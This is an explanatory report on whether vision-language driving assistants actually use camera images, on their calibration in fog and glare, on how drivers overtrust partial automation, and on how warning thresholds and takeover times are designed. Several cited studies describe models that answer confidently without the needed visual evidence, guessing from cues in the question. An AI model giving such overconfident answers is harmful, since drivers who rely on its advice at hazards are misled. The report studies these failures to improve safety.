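The first four models lost almost no accuracy without a picture, so their accuracy with a picture is poor evidence that they used it. The last two fell below the 33% expected from guessing, possibly because they declined to answer some questions and the test counted refusals as errors. For a driver, declining would be better than guessing.

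The models had clues to guess from. The questions specified the camera and the object's position in its image, and most vehicles in the underlying recordings were going straight ahead. Xie and colleagues balanced the answer options to reduce this problem, but a model could still infer a good deal from the position. A driver's question, such as "Is it clear?", contains fewer clues.

Guessing was even harder to detect in open-ended advice. Another language model graded GPT-4o's answers about what the car should do. They scored 75.8 out of 100 with clean images, 75.4 with corrupted ones and 73.2 with black ones, which showed nothing of the road.

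The models did have some information about the state of the image. When the question mentioned the snow, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by 8 percentage points and LLaVA-NeXT's by 32, and some replies included a warning that the image did not allow an accurate answer. When asked directly about the weather corruptions, the smaller Qwen2-VL model identified 77% of them and the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model identified 70%. But that LLaVA-1.5 model still answered "going ahead" under every kind of corruption. A car could add a note about fog to each question, but it would need a reliable fog detector, and the note might make the model refuse questions it could have answered.

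### What has improved in 2026

A black image is an extreme case. More often, the camera shows the right vehicle but not enough information to answer the question. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tests this with DriveAnswer, in which each question appears twice, once with the necessary images and once with some missing, such as the earlier frames that show whether a car is moving. When images are missing, the right response is to abstain. The table gives results for five openly available models on 2,830 pairs.

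| Model | Right with the evidence | Answered without it | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3% | 30.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 50.7% | 17.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4% | 55.9% | 13.7% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.6% | 59.0% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5% | 70.6% | 8.6% |

Even Gemma-4-12B, the best of the five models, answered about 30% of the questions when the necessary images were missing. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 83% of the time about whether objects were moving when it had the full sequence, but it passed both halves of the test in only 1% of cases because it nearly always answered without the sequence too.

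Nguyen and colleagues then trained Gemma and Qwen on similar pairs from other scenes. The share of questions the models answered without the evidence fell to 0.4% for Gemma and 1.7% for Qwen, and their accuracy with the evidence rose to more than 80%. This shows that a small model can learn to abstain. However, the training and test questions came from the same set of city recordings, and evidence was removed from both in the same ways. The images were also unaltered, so the result does not show that the models would abstain in fog.

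*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used recordings made in real bad weather by a car with a camera, a laser scanner and radar. The models tested included two large commercial ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When asked what to do in poor visibility, GPT-5 chose the right cautious action 92% of the time and Gemini almost 100%. They were much worse at judging whether a given sensor could detect an object fully, partly or not at all. GPT-5 was right 44% of the time and Gemini 54%. GPT-5 identified the main risk in 53% of cases and Gemini in 68%.

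A model could score high on the first of these tasks by always choosing the most cautious option, so the score is a poor measure of what a model can see. One small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, chose the right cautious action 99.5% of the time but judged visibility correctly in only 13.5% of cases. Gemini may also lead GPT-5 partly because Yan and colleagues used Gemini to refine the labels and questions.

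None of these tests included the strongest models available in late 2026. Small models are still relevant because a car has limited computing power and needs answers quickly.

### Calibration on driving questions

Few researchers have measured whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy on driving questions. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, call the subject "largely underexplored". Their team, which includes Mercedes-Benz researchers, tested five models of up to 10 billion parameters on clean images and on images with artificial glare, fog, motion blur and lens dirt. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), both in percent, on 1,117 questions about city scenes.

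| Model | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, glare | ECE, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 49.5 | 29.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 | 54.7 | 29.8 | 63.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 | 29.5 | 37.2 | 40.4 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 | 19.1 | 45.1 | 21.9 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 | 23.8 | 36.4 | 22.0 |

If Qwen was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error. Its average confidence would then be 92% with clean images and 93% with glare, even though glare lowered its accuracy by almost 13 percentage points. Fog lowered its accuracy much less, to 40.6%.

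The two models made for driving, Alpamayo and DriveFusionQA, had the lowest calibration errors, but a low error was not always useful. On questions from French driving-theory tests, DriveFusionQA had the lowest ECE of the five models, at 13.5%, yet a separate uncertainty score, which accounts for how much the image contributed to the answer, was no better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Mammen and colleagues also tried a method that directs the model towards the relevant parts of the image. On the same questions, it raised Alpamayo's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points but made its calibration worse.

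These measurements of five small models show that overconfidence on driving questions can be severe, but not how common it is among larger models. The paper also does not specify how the researchers obtained the confidence values used to calculate the ECE.

### One foggy junction, two answers

Suppose a driver stops at a junction without traffic lights and asks the assistant whether it is safe to pull out. Fog hides the road to the left beyond about 40 metres, and a white van is waiting on the right.

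A model that uses the picture might reply: "A white van is waiting on the right. I can see only about 40 metres to the left, so I can't tell whether anything is coming." A model that guesses might reply: "Visibility is reduced by fog. Check for crossing traffic and pedestrians, and pull out slowly when the way is clear."

The second answer sounds competent and contains nothing false, but anyone could have written it after hearing only the words "fog" and "junction". It also leaves out the most important fact, that the camera cannot show whether the way is clear.

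All three measures of confidence could be higher for the guess. Its stock phrases consist of very predictable tokens, while the probability of a specific distance is split among "30 metres", "40 metres" and "50 metres". If the developers asked the model ten times, the general advice would hardly change, but the estimated distance might. A model could also easily attach "95% sure" to advice that is correct at almost any foggy junction.

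Changing the picture is a better test. If the van disappears from the image, the first answer should change and the second will not. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) ran a similar test on six small open models. They added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear scenes and repeated yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. Fog changed 32.5% of the answers on average, ranging from 17% for Moondream to 40% for PaliGemma. Some answers should stay the same in fog, so these are not error rates. But Moondream was right on 80% of questions about night scenes and only 37% about clear days, which is consistent with answering yes to every precaution.

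The wording of the question also affected accuracy. When Gangisetty and colleagues added a negation to the question, five of the six models were right between 37% and 52% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would be. A driver who asks "Is it unsafe to pull out?" may therefore get a less reliable answer than one who asks "Is it safe?"

### Assistants in cars and the drivers who use them

An assistant can judge a junction only if it receives the car's camera images. One that opens windows, plays music or answers general questions may not receive them, even if it speaks just as fluently. Buyers cannot tell from some carmakers' descriptions whether an assistant can give advice about the road ahead. For example, Mercedes-Benz has announced a "human-like virtual assistant powered by generative AI", and NIO presents its Nomi as the world's first in-vehicle artificial intelligence, according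 to titles cited in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* (2026).

Fluent conversation may affect how drivers feel about an assistant more than how competent they think it is. In *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025), people who talked freely with a ChatGPT-based agent while driving rated their emotional trust in it at 3.77, compared with 2.63 for an agent with scripted replies. Their trust in the competence of the two agents was about the same, at 4.82 and 4.64.

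*Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025) comes closer to studying advice about the road. Participants rated their trust before and after reviewing a vision-language system's output on described scenarios, including a rollover and a pile-up in bad weather. But they had time to think as they read, unlike a driver at a foggy junction. Neither experiment measured whether drivers would follow confident advice that was wrong.

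## How do drivers come to overtrust the system?

Drivers learn what an assistance system can do mainly by using it, and on most days it works, so even careful drivers can come to overtrust it. After 20,000 kilometres without a fault, a driver has good reason to expect the next trip to go well, but may have learned nothing about how the system handles sleet or an overturned lorry.

### Trust that matches what the system can do

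*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust, whether in a person or a machine, as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Later studies of drivers often build on its account of trust.

Lee and See use three terms for how well trust fits the machine:

- Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the machine's capability. Overtrust leads to misuse, which means relying on the machine where it does not work. Distrust leads to disuse, which means rejecting help that would have been good.
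- Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. It is low if a driver trusts a system that is right 70% of the time almost as much as one that is right 99% of the time.
- Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A driver may trust the car to keep its distance but not to steer (functional specificity), or trust it less as soon as the rain starts (temporal specificity).

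Temporal specificity, the degree to which a driver's trust changes with the situation, matters most for unfamiliar roads. Suppose lane keeping works over 99.9% of the distance on dry roads but only 60% in sleet, and sleet accounts for 1% of driving, so the average is 99.5%. A driver who expects 99.5% everywhere is right on average but trusts the system far too much in sleet. Similarly, a model can be overconfident in rare weather even when its expected calibration error is low.

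People can trust a machine because of its performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) or its purpose (what its designers built it for). Most drivers can observe only its performance. They can't tell from past performance that strange scenes are risky, but they could guess it before meeting one if they knew that a lane model learns from example pictures.

Drivers also have some trust in the system before their first trip. Russell (2018), in slides for the US regulator NHTSA, lists news reports and blogs among the sources of these early expectations. Less is known about how trust then adjusts to experience, and Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, says that research on the psychological processes involved is scarce.

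A trusting personality does not seem to be the main problem. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine is doing.

### Why rare failures teach drivers so little

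Two imaginary systems each fail on about five of the 500 trips their owners make in a year. System A fails at random, on one trip in 100. System B fails only in sleet, which its owner drives through on ten trips each winter, and it fails on half of those. Someone who buys system A in April and makes 300 trips by the end of October has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The owner of system B sees none in the same period, and then has a 50% chance of a failure on the first trip in sleet.

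On dry roads, system B behaves exactly like a system that never fails, so the driver could not have told the two apart by taking more dry trips. Failures on out-of-distribution inputs tend to follow system B's pattern, because the ordinary roads where drivers gain their experience also dominate the training data.

Drivers can also overlook failures. If the system loses track of the lane line for two seconds on a straight road, the car barely moves sideways, and the driver may count the trip as another success. Lee and See give an extreme case from shipping. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew intervening before it ran aground.

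Making the system more reliable can weaken the driver as a backup. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) call this the irony of automation, in which drivers become less attentive and less able to take back control as the system improves. A better system may still be safer overall. Suppose an improvement cuts failures from 100 to 10, while the share that end in a crash because the driver doesn't catch them rises from 2% to 10%. Crashes then fall from two to one. If the share instead rises to 30%, crashes increase to three. Whether an improvement reduces crashes therefore depends on how much less attentive drivers become, and researchers can only learn that by observing them.

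### A month with partial automation

*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports two month-long studies that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, conducted with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

In the first, 29 volunteers drove a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed but requires hands on the wheel. Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist than without it. The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group, which had the newest software, was distracted more than 30% of the time with the system on, with little change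 over the month. The institute's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier Volvo study in which drivers were more than twice as likely to seem disengaged after a month of use.

The second study followed 14 people who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 and had never used partial automation before. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot checked attention only by measuring turning force on the steering wheel. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough.

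Between the first and the fourth week, the number of initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number that escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to respond in time, usually by nudging the wheel. But around these reminders, they looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than at first. Habits varied widely between drivers. One person accounted for 12 of the 16 times a driver ignored every warning and the car locked them out of Autopilot.

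These studies measured reliance rather than trust. Drivers may switch the system on when the road is easy and they want to check their phone, so some of the extra distraction may come from when they choose to use it. That doesn't explain as well why distraction grew over the weeks. Drivers can also forget about the system without believing it is perfect. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one Tesla user described forgetting "to do the nudging" while listening to music or talking on the phone.

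Larger surveys suggest that such habits are common, although the surveys depend on what owners are willing to admit. According to Reuters' *Many U.S. drivers treat partially automated cars as self-driving* (2022), regular users of three systems told IIHS that they were more likely to eat or text while using the system than while driving unassisted.

The system's design may also affect these habits. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes an IIHS survey of 1,260 owners. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, whereas General Motors' and Tesla's stop steering. *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*, in Autobody News, reported that the Ford and Nissan owners were 40% to 48% less likely than the others to take their hands off the wheel. However, people who choose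 a Ford may differ in other ways from people who choose a Tesla.

### A wrong picture of the system

Drivers can also watch the road less because they are wrong about which of the car's functions are on. This mistake, called mode confusion, becomes more likely as cars offer more functions.

In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) studied this with 16 drivers on a public highway near Gothenburg, Sweden. The test car, a Volvo, had a real Level 2 system, which needs constant supervision, and a simulated Level 3 system, which does not. A person hidden in the back seat drove during the Level 3 sections. The drivers received instructions on both systems beforehand, and each used two displays, one of them designed to make the driver's responsibilities clearer.

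Drivers confused the modes and made other errors with both displays. Novakazi and colleagues attribute this largely to the drivers' existing ideas about automation. That is plausible, but they did not set out to measure which display worked better, so the clearer one may still have reduced errors. The study also cannot show how often owners confuse modes in their own cars, because it covered only sixteen people on a 45-minute drive.

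Many owners do not know which driver assistance functions their car has. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 US owners of recent models that come with both adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, and lane keeping assist. Of these owners, 17.1% believed their car lacked adaptive cruise control and 29.4% believed it lacked lane keeping assist. Because every car had both functions, the survey could not detect the more dangerous mistake of believing that a car has lane keeping assist when it does not.

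Knowing a system's limits seems to help most when the driver can see one coming. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise situations in which automation would predictably fail. When such a failure approached, the drivers changed how they watched the road, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than in failures they could not predict. The experiment had no untrained group, so it does not show how much of this came from the training.

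Drivers can often predict that the system will have trouble in fog, where they see poorly themselves. But a trained model may also fail to recognise objects that are obvious to a person, such as an overturned lorry. A driver who assumes that the car detects whatever is easy to see may be especially relaxed about such an object.

### Looking at the hazard without acting

Victor and colleagues tested what happens when the first failure comes after a long faultless drive. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, and the crash figures below come from 76 of them. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later analysed these 76 drivers' reactions in detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

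Each of the 76 participants spent 30 minutes supervising a Volvo XC90 that seemed to drive itself behind another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back secretly controlled it. The researchers had told participants to supervise the car and intervene when necessary, giving examples such as objects in the lane. The car reminded them to watch the road if they looked away for too long or too often. Thirty participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

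As drivers came over a crest, they could first see a stationary object, either a balloon shaped like a car or a bag of rubbish, about 11 seconds before reaching it. The car ahead then hid the object until it swerved out of the lane about 3 seconds before impact. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made little difference. Of the 30 who had to do so, 9 crashed, as did 12 of the 46 who did not have to. About a third of the drivers who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never steered. Almost all of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

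Pipkorn and colleagues divided the drivers by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle the situation, leaving out four whose answers fell in the middle. The times are medians, in seconds before the car reached the object.

| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.57 | 7.34 |
| Hands on the wheel, if off before | 1.23 | 2.40 |
| Start of steering | 1.10 | 1.91 |
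| Crashed | 21 | 0 |

Both groups noticed something unusual at about the same time, but the high-trust group waited longer before acting. At 70 km/h, they travelled about 16 metres further before steering. All but one of the drivers had their eyes on the road in those final seconds, so a camera that monitors gaze would not have detected a problem with them.

However, 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. One difference may have been how much drivers had watched the road beforehand, as most of those who crashed had looked at the road ahead relatively little during the preceding half hour.

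The link with trust is weaker evidence than the crash count because the drivers rated their trust after the event. Someone who has just failed to steer may explain it by saying they trusted the car. The empty track, the soft obstacle and the researcher in the back seat may also have made people more willing to wait. On the other hand, the drivers had only half an hour to build up trust, far less than months of commuting would give them. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two real crashes of this general kind, in which a Ford with its hands-free system on hit stationary vehicles at highway speed.

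Drivers have also reacted late in situations other than the first failure of a test-track car. In the simulator experiment *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers responded to hazards later with a Level 2 system on than when driving manually, and came closer to a collision.

### When people can see the confidence

None of these drivers knew how confident the system was. In a separate line of research, people are shown a confidence figure that is deliberately wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two online experiments with 126 people each. Participants judged whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw an "AI" answer with its confidence and could change their own. The "AI" was a set of prepared answers, 70% of them correct. On their own, participants were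 right about 65% of the time.

The researchers varied only the AI's confidence. It averaged 80% for one group, 70% for another and 60% for the third, so the AI was overconfident, well calibrated or underconfident. In the first experiment, participants did ten practice tasks without learning the right answers, then did 30 more tasks. In the second, the researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and gave them feedback on the practice tasks.

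| Average confidence | Told and given feedback | Recognised the mismatch | Switched to wrong advice | Did not switch to right advice | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | No | 26% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| 70% | No | – | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| 60% | No | 29% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 74% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |
| 70% | Yes | – | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| 60% | Yes | 76% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |

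(The figures for not switching to right advice are high throughout, apparently because they include tasks in which the participant had the right answer from the start.)

Without help, only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, fewer than the 33% expected from guessing among the three options. Most thought its confidence was about right. People with the overconfident AI followed more wrong advice than those with the calibrated AI, and the AI improved their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for the calibrated group.

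Telling people about the AI's overconfidence led them to follow less of its wrong advice but also to reject more of its right advice, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. Learning that the AI's confidence was unreliable made them doubt its advice. Their trust in its answers fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the answers were as accurate as before.

These effects are probably not the same size in driving. Participants had time to think, risked nothing and formed their own opinion before seeing the advice, whereas a driver has only seconds to react, may not have been watching the road and usually sees no confidence figure. Li and colleagues warn that people may behave more cautiously when the stakes are high.

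The difficulty of noticing overconfidence is more likely to transfer to driving, because it came from a lack of feedback, and drivers often lack feedback too. If a car follows a seam of tar as though it were a lane line, it does not alert the driver to the mistake afterwards. The mismatch in the experiment was also only ten percentage points. A larger one might be easier to notice, but only if the driver encounters it often enough to see a pattern. The drop in trust after disclosure is another reason to correct a model's confidence instead of just warning drivers that it is unreliable.

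### What drivers see instead of a number

It is unclear how many production cars, if any, show drivers the system's confidence as a number. The Tesla in the IIHS study and the test cars in Gothenburg gave drivers information through icons, messages, lights and sounds. Drivers therefore have to judge the system's confidence from other signs, most of which can look the same whether the model is right or wrong.

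Smooth steering probably does the most to make drivers overtrust the system. Pipkorn and colleagues expect drivers to steer more and trust the system less if the car wanders within its lane or sometimes leaves it. But smoothness depends on how steadily the car follows the model's estimate of the lane, even if that estimate is wrong. A model that wavered between a lane line and a tar seam might make the car twitch, which would alert the driver. If the model instead confidently mistakes the seam for the line, it can guide the car smoothly along the seam, and the driver may get no such warning.

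A steady icon can also lead drivers to overtrust the system, because it can stay the same when the system's confidence falls sharply. After hundreds of uneventful trips with the icon on, a driver has little reason to question it.

A system's name, such as Autopilot or Super Cruise, and its maker's public claims shape drivers' expectations before their first drive. Mohammad and colleagues cite research suggesting that clear names help drivers understand more accurately what a system does. However, even a modest name stays the same when the weather changes, so drivers can't tell from it when to trust the system less.

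The absence of warnings may be the hardest sign of safety for drivers to unlearn. On ordinary roads, no warning nearly always means no problem, so drivers learn to treat the two as the same. Attention reminders can reinforce this habit. When a driver nudges the wheel and the message disappears, the driver may take that as confirmation that all is well, but the car has only registered a hand on the wheel.

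### Drivers who switch the system off

Not all drivers come to overtrust these systems. *System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA*, by Klingegård and Larsson, reports a survey conducted in March 2021, at the end of winter. Of the 636 respondents whose cars had lane keeping assist, 175 (28%) did not use it, compared with 10% for adaptive cruise control. Among those who did use lane keeping assist, only 57% had it on often or always, and only 8% were comfortable using it near roadworks.

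The survey asked users in which situations they had had to turn the system off although they wanted to use it.

| Reason | Adaptive cruise control (1,002 users) | Lane keeping assist (461 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad weather | 31% | 48% |
| Glare | 6% | 45% |
| Darkness | 7% | 21% |
| Complex traffic | 43% | 27% |
| Dirty sensors | 45% | 13% |

Many of these drivers evidently knew that lane keeping works less well in some conditions, such as snow and low sun. This is the temporal specificity that Lee and See describe. It also fits the comparison of systems A and B, since Swedish drivers encounter bad weather often enough each winter to learn from it. Among lane-keeping users who had experienced at least one such limitation, 23% had never switched the system off for making driving unpleasant, compared with 48% of those who had experienced none.

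The figures may overstate how vigilant the drivers were. Klingegård and Larsson also describe these as situations in which drivers could not activate the system, so in some cases it may have been unavailable before the driver made any decision. The survey recruited its respondents through a Facebook advertisement, 87% of the lane-keeping users were men, and most respondents described themselves as early adopters of technology, so they may know more about their cars than the average owner. The survey also relied on memory, and people are more likely to remember switching a system off than failing to notice that they should have.

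Distrusting the system can also make driving less safe. Klingegård and Larsson cite research in which cars with lane keeping assist were 9% less likely to run off the road. A driver who turns the function off during a snowstorm and leaves it off until summer loses that protection on the clear roads where it works best. A driver may also distrust one function and overtrust another. Someone annoyed by lane keeping on narrow roads could switch it off for good, yet rely completely on adaptive cruise control to detect a stopped car.

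## When and how should the car tell the driver that it is unsure?

A driver who sees only a steady icon is unlikely to notice when the system can no longer handle the situation, so the car has to signal this. But every needless alert annoys the driver and makes the next one easier to ignore. Designers therefore have to decide how likely a failure must be before the car warns the driver, and how early the warning should come.

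### The warning threshold

Let p be the probability that the system is failing in a way that requires the driver to act. A false alarm has a cost F and a miss has a cost M, both in the same unit. If the car warns, the expected cost is (1 − p)F, since the warning is needless with probability 1 − p. If it stays silent, the expected cost is pM. Warning is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

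p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should warn the driver when the probability of failure exceeds 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. It should therefore warn at a probability of 2%, even though 98% of such warnings will be needless.

With a threshold this low, a small error in the probability can keep the car from warning the driver. Suppose the true probability of failure in sleet is 10% but the system estimates 0.5%. It gives no warning, and the expected cost is 0.10 × 99 = 9.9, compared with 0.9 for a warning. The error of 9.5 percentage points is smaller than the average calibration error that remained in the DonkeyCar experiment after the full correction.

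The car cannot calculate p by subtracting the lane model's confidence from 1 either, because p must also account for lines in the wrong place and objects the model has missed.

The rule assumes that every justified warning prevents the harm. If drivers respond in time to only a share r of them, the expected loss from warning becomes (1 − p)F + p(1 − r)M, and the threshold rises to F / (F + rM). With r = 0.5, the threshold is 2% instead of 1%, so the car should warn less often if drivers often ignore the warning.

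The costs are a matter of judgement. A maker concerned mainly with crashes will set M very high, which pushes the threshold towards zero, while one worried about owners permanently switching the system off will set F higher.

### Why most warnings would be false

Failures are rare, which greatly lowers the share of warnings that are right. Suppose the system is degraded for one second in every 1,000, and a monitor that checks it once a second flags 95% of the degraded seconds and 5% of the normal ones. About 2% of the flagged seconds would actually be degraded.

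| | Seconds per hour | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Normal | 3,596.4 | 179.8 |

Only 3.4 of the 183 flags are right, or about 2%. The driver would get about 180 false alarms an hour, three a minute.

Yet under the warning rule, the car should pass every flag on to the driver, because a flag raises the probability of degradation from 0.1% to 1.9%, above the 1% threshold. If each degraded second counts as one possible miss, staying silent carries a penalty of 3.6 × 99 = 356 an hour. Warning carries a penalty of 198, with 180 from false alarms and 18 from the few degraded seconds the monitor misses.

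The calculation wrongly assumes that drivers respond to every alarm equally, however many they have already heard. In this example, the monitor does more harm than giving no warnings if drivers respond to fewer than about 53% of the correct ones, and at three alarms a minute they would probably respond to far fewer. This loss of trust in alarms is called the cry-wolf effect, and *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) lists it among the side effects that designers should avoid.

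For half of the warnings to be right at the same detection rate, the monitor could flag no more than 0.095% of normal seconds, about a fiftieth of the rate in the example. At that rate, it would still give more than three false alarms an hour.

### Fewer false alarms but later warnings

The simplest remedy is to wait for more evidence. If the car warns only after three flags in a row, and the monitor's errors from one second to the next are independent, the chance of a false alarm in any three normal seconds is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, which is about one false alarm every two hours. But the warning comes at least two seconds after the first flag, by which time a car at 110 km/h has travelled another 61 metres. A failure that lasts only two seconds produces no warning.

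The assumption that successive flags are independent is also optimistic. An unusual road surface may trigger the monitor for a whole minute, in which case three flags in a row are hardly better evidence than one. Averaging removes flicker but not errors that last as long as the scene causing them.

Some false alarms do less harm than others, so the car can use graded alerts. If the harm of a needless dashboard symbol is scored as 0.1 and that of a needless tone as 1, the thresholds are about 0.1% for the symbol and 1% for the tone. The car can therefore show the symbol early and often, and keep the tone for more serious doubts. But a driver looking at a phone will not see the symbol. If the car waits three seconds for a reaction before sounding the tone, it travels 92 metres in that time at 110 km/h.

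The car can also slow down, which gives the driver more time whether or not the warning is right. But needless braking on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision. If needless braking is given a harm of 10, the threshold for braking is 10 / (10 + 99), or about 9%, so the car would need a much higher probability of failure to brake than to sound a tone.

### How much time does a driver need?

At 110 km/h a car covers 30.6 metres a second, so a driver who needs 5 seconds to take over travels 153 metres before doing so. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a stopped lorry comes into view only 3.3 seconds before the car reaches it. The car therefore has to warn this driver about the fog, because a warning that depends on the camera detecting the lorry would come too late, however good the detector.

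Slowing down after the lorry appears doesn't solve this problem. If the car brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, during the driver's 5 seconds, it still covers 128 metres. To give the driver 5 seconds within 100 metres, the car must already be travelling at 72 km/h or less when the lorry comes into view. Braking gently from 110 km/h to that speed takes more than 130 metres, so the car would have to start slowing down before it reached the thick fog.

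Whether 5 seconds is realistic depends heavily on the situation. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Takeover time here is the time from the request, or from the critical event if there is no request, until the driver steers, brakes or presses a button. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and added figures from real cars. The table shows how widely the results vary.

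| Situation | Takeover time |
|---|---|
| Average of 520 results in the 129 studies | 2.72 s (results ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s) |
| Braking for a conspicuous red stop sign | 0.87 s (standard deviation 0.24 s) |
| Request with a 60-second countdown | 19.8 s (standard deviation 9.3 s) |
| 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers | 1.14 s (makers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 s) |

The manufacturers' drivers were faster than those in most of the experiments, but they may have been trained test drivers who were expecting trouble.

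Drivers also take longer to take over when they are given more time. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of 25 studies in which the average takeover time was 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds to respond, 2.05 when they had 4, 2.69 when they had 6 and 3.04 when they had 7. A long takeover time may therefore mean that the driver saw no need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues want future research to separate how fast drivers can respond from how fast they choose to.

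In their analysis, drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had no device in their hands and no visual task, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. The effect of practice matters because ordinary drivers face their first real failure without it. Requests with sound or vibration led to faster takeovers than purely visual ones, which is a reason not to rely on a change of icon. Age had no consistent effect.

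Average takeover times hide the drivers who are most at risk. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. Most drivers are quicker than the average and a few are much slower, so a car that allowed only the average time would give a large minority of them too little. In the analysis of 129 studies, the spread also grew with the average, so in situations where drivers are slower on average, it is also harder to predict how slow a particular driver will be.

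Liang and colleagues propose giving the driver the predicted takeover time plus a buffer for steadying the car and completing a manoeuvre. They calculated that earlier studies, which recommend 5 to 15 seconds in total, imply an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels 264 metres in those 8.65 seconds. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a car that waited to see the obstacle before alerting the driver could allow that much time only at 42 km/h or less.

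A takeover request can come too early. A driver who gets one long before there is anything to see may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues describe takeovers as improving with extra time only up to a point. According to one study they reviewed, 7 seconds of warning can be suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

Most of this research concerns drivers who are allowed to look away. A driver supervising a Level 2 system should already be watching the road and may need less time to understand the scene. But the high-trust drivers on the Volvo test track were also watching, and they still steered very late. They had no warning, so part of their delay was the time they took to accept that the car would not act. A clear alert might shorten that time.

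### Showing uncertainty all the time

The car can display its level of uncertainty throughout the journey, rather than only when that level passes a threshold, so that the driver knows when to pay more attention. Several simulator experiments have tested this, mostly with highly automated cars.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed one group of drivers a face with an uncertain expression in the instrument cluster whenever the situation was unclear. Another group drove without it. Both groups had other tasks to do and experienced automation of high and low reliability. When the automation failed, the drivers who had been shown the face had more time left before a collision. They also knew more about the system's fallibility, but trusted it more.

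Helldin and colleagues (2013) displayed uncertainty with seven bars, one for each level. According to Kunze and colleagues, drivers who saw the bars looked away from the road for longer than the control group but still took over faster. They also trusted the automation less. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) notes that showing uncertainty raised trust in one of the two experiments and lowered it in the other.

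The contrast may matter less than it seems. A good display should lower trust in fog and leave it unchanged on a clear road, so average trust over the whole drive can rise or fall. It is more useful to know whether trust follows the system's ability from moment to moment, which Kunze and colleagues measured.

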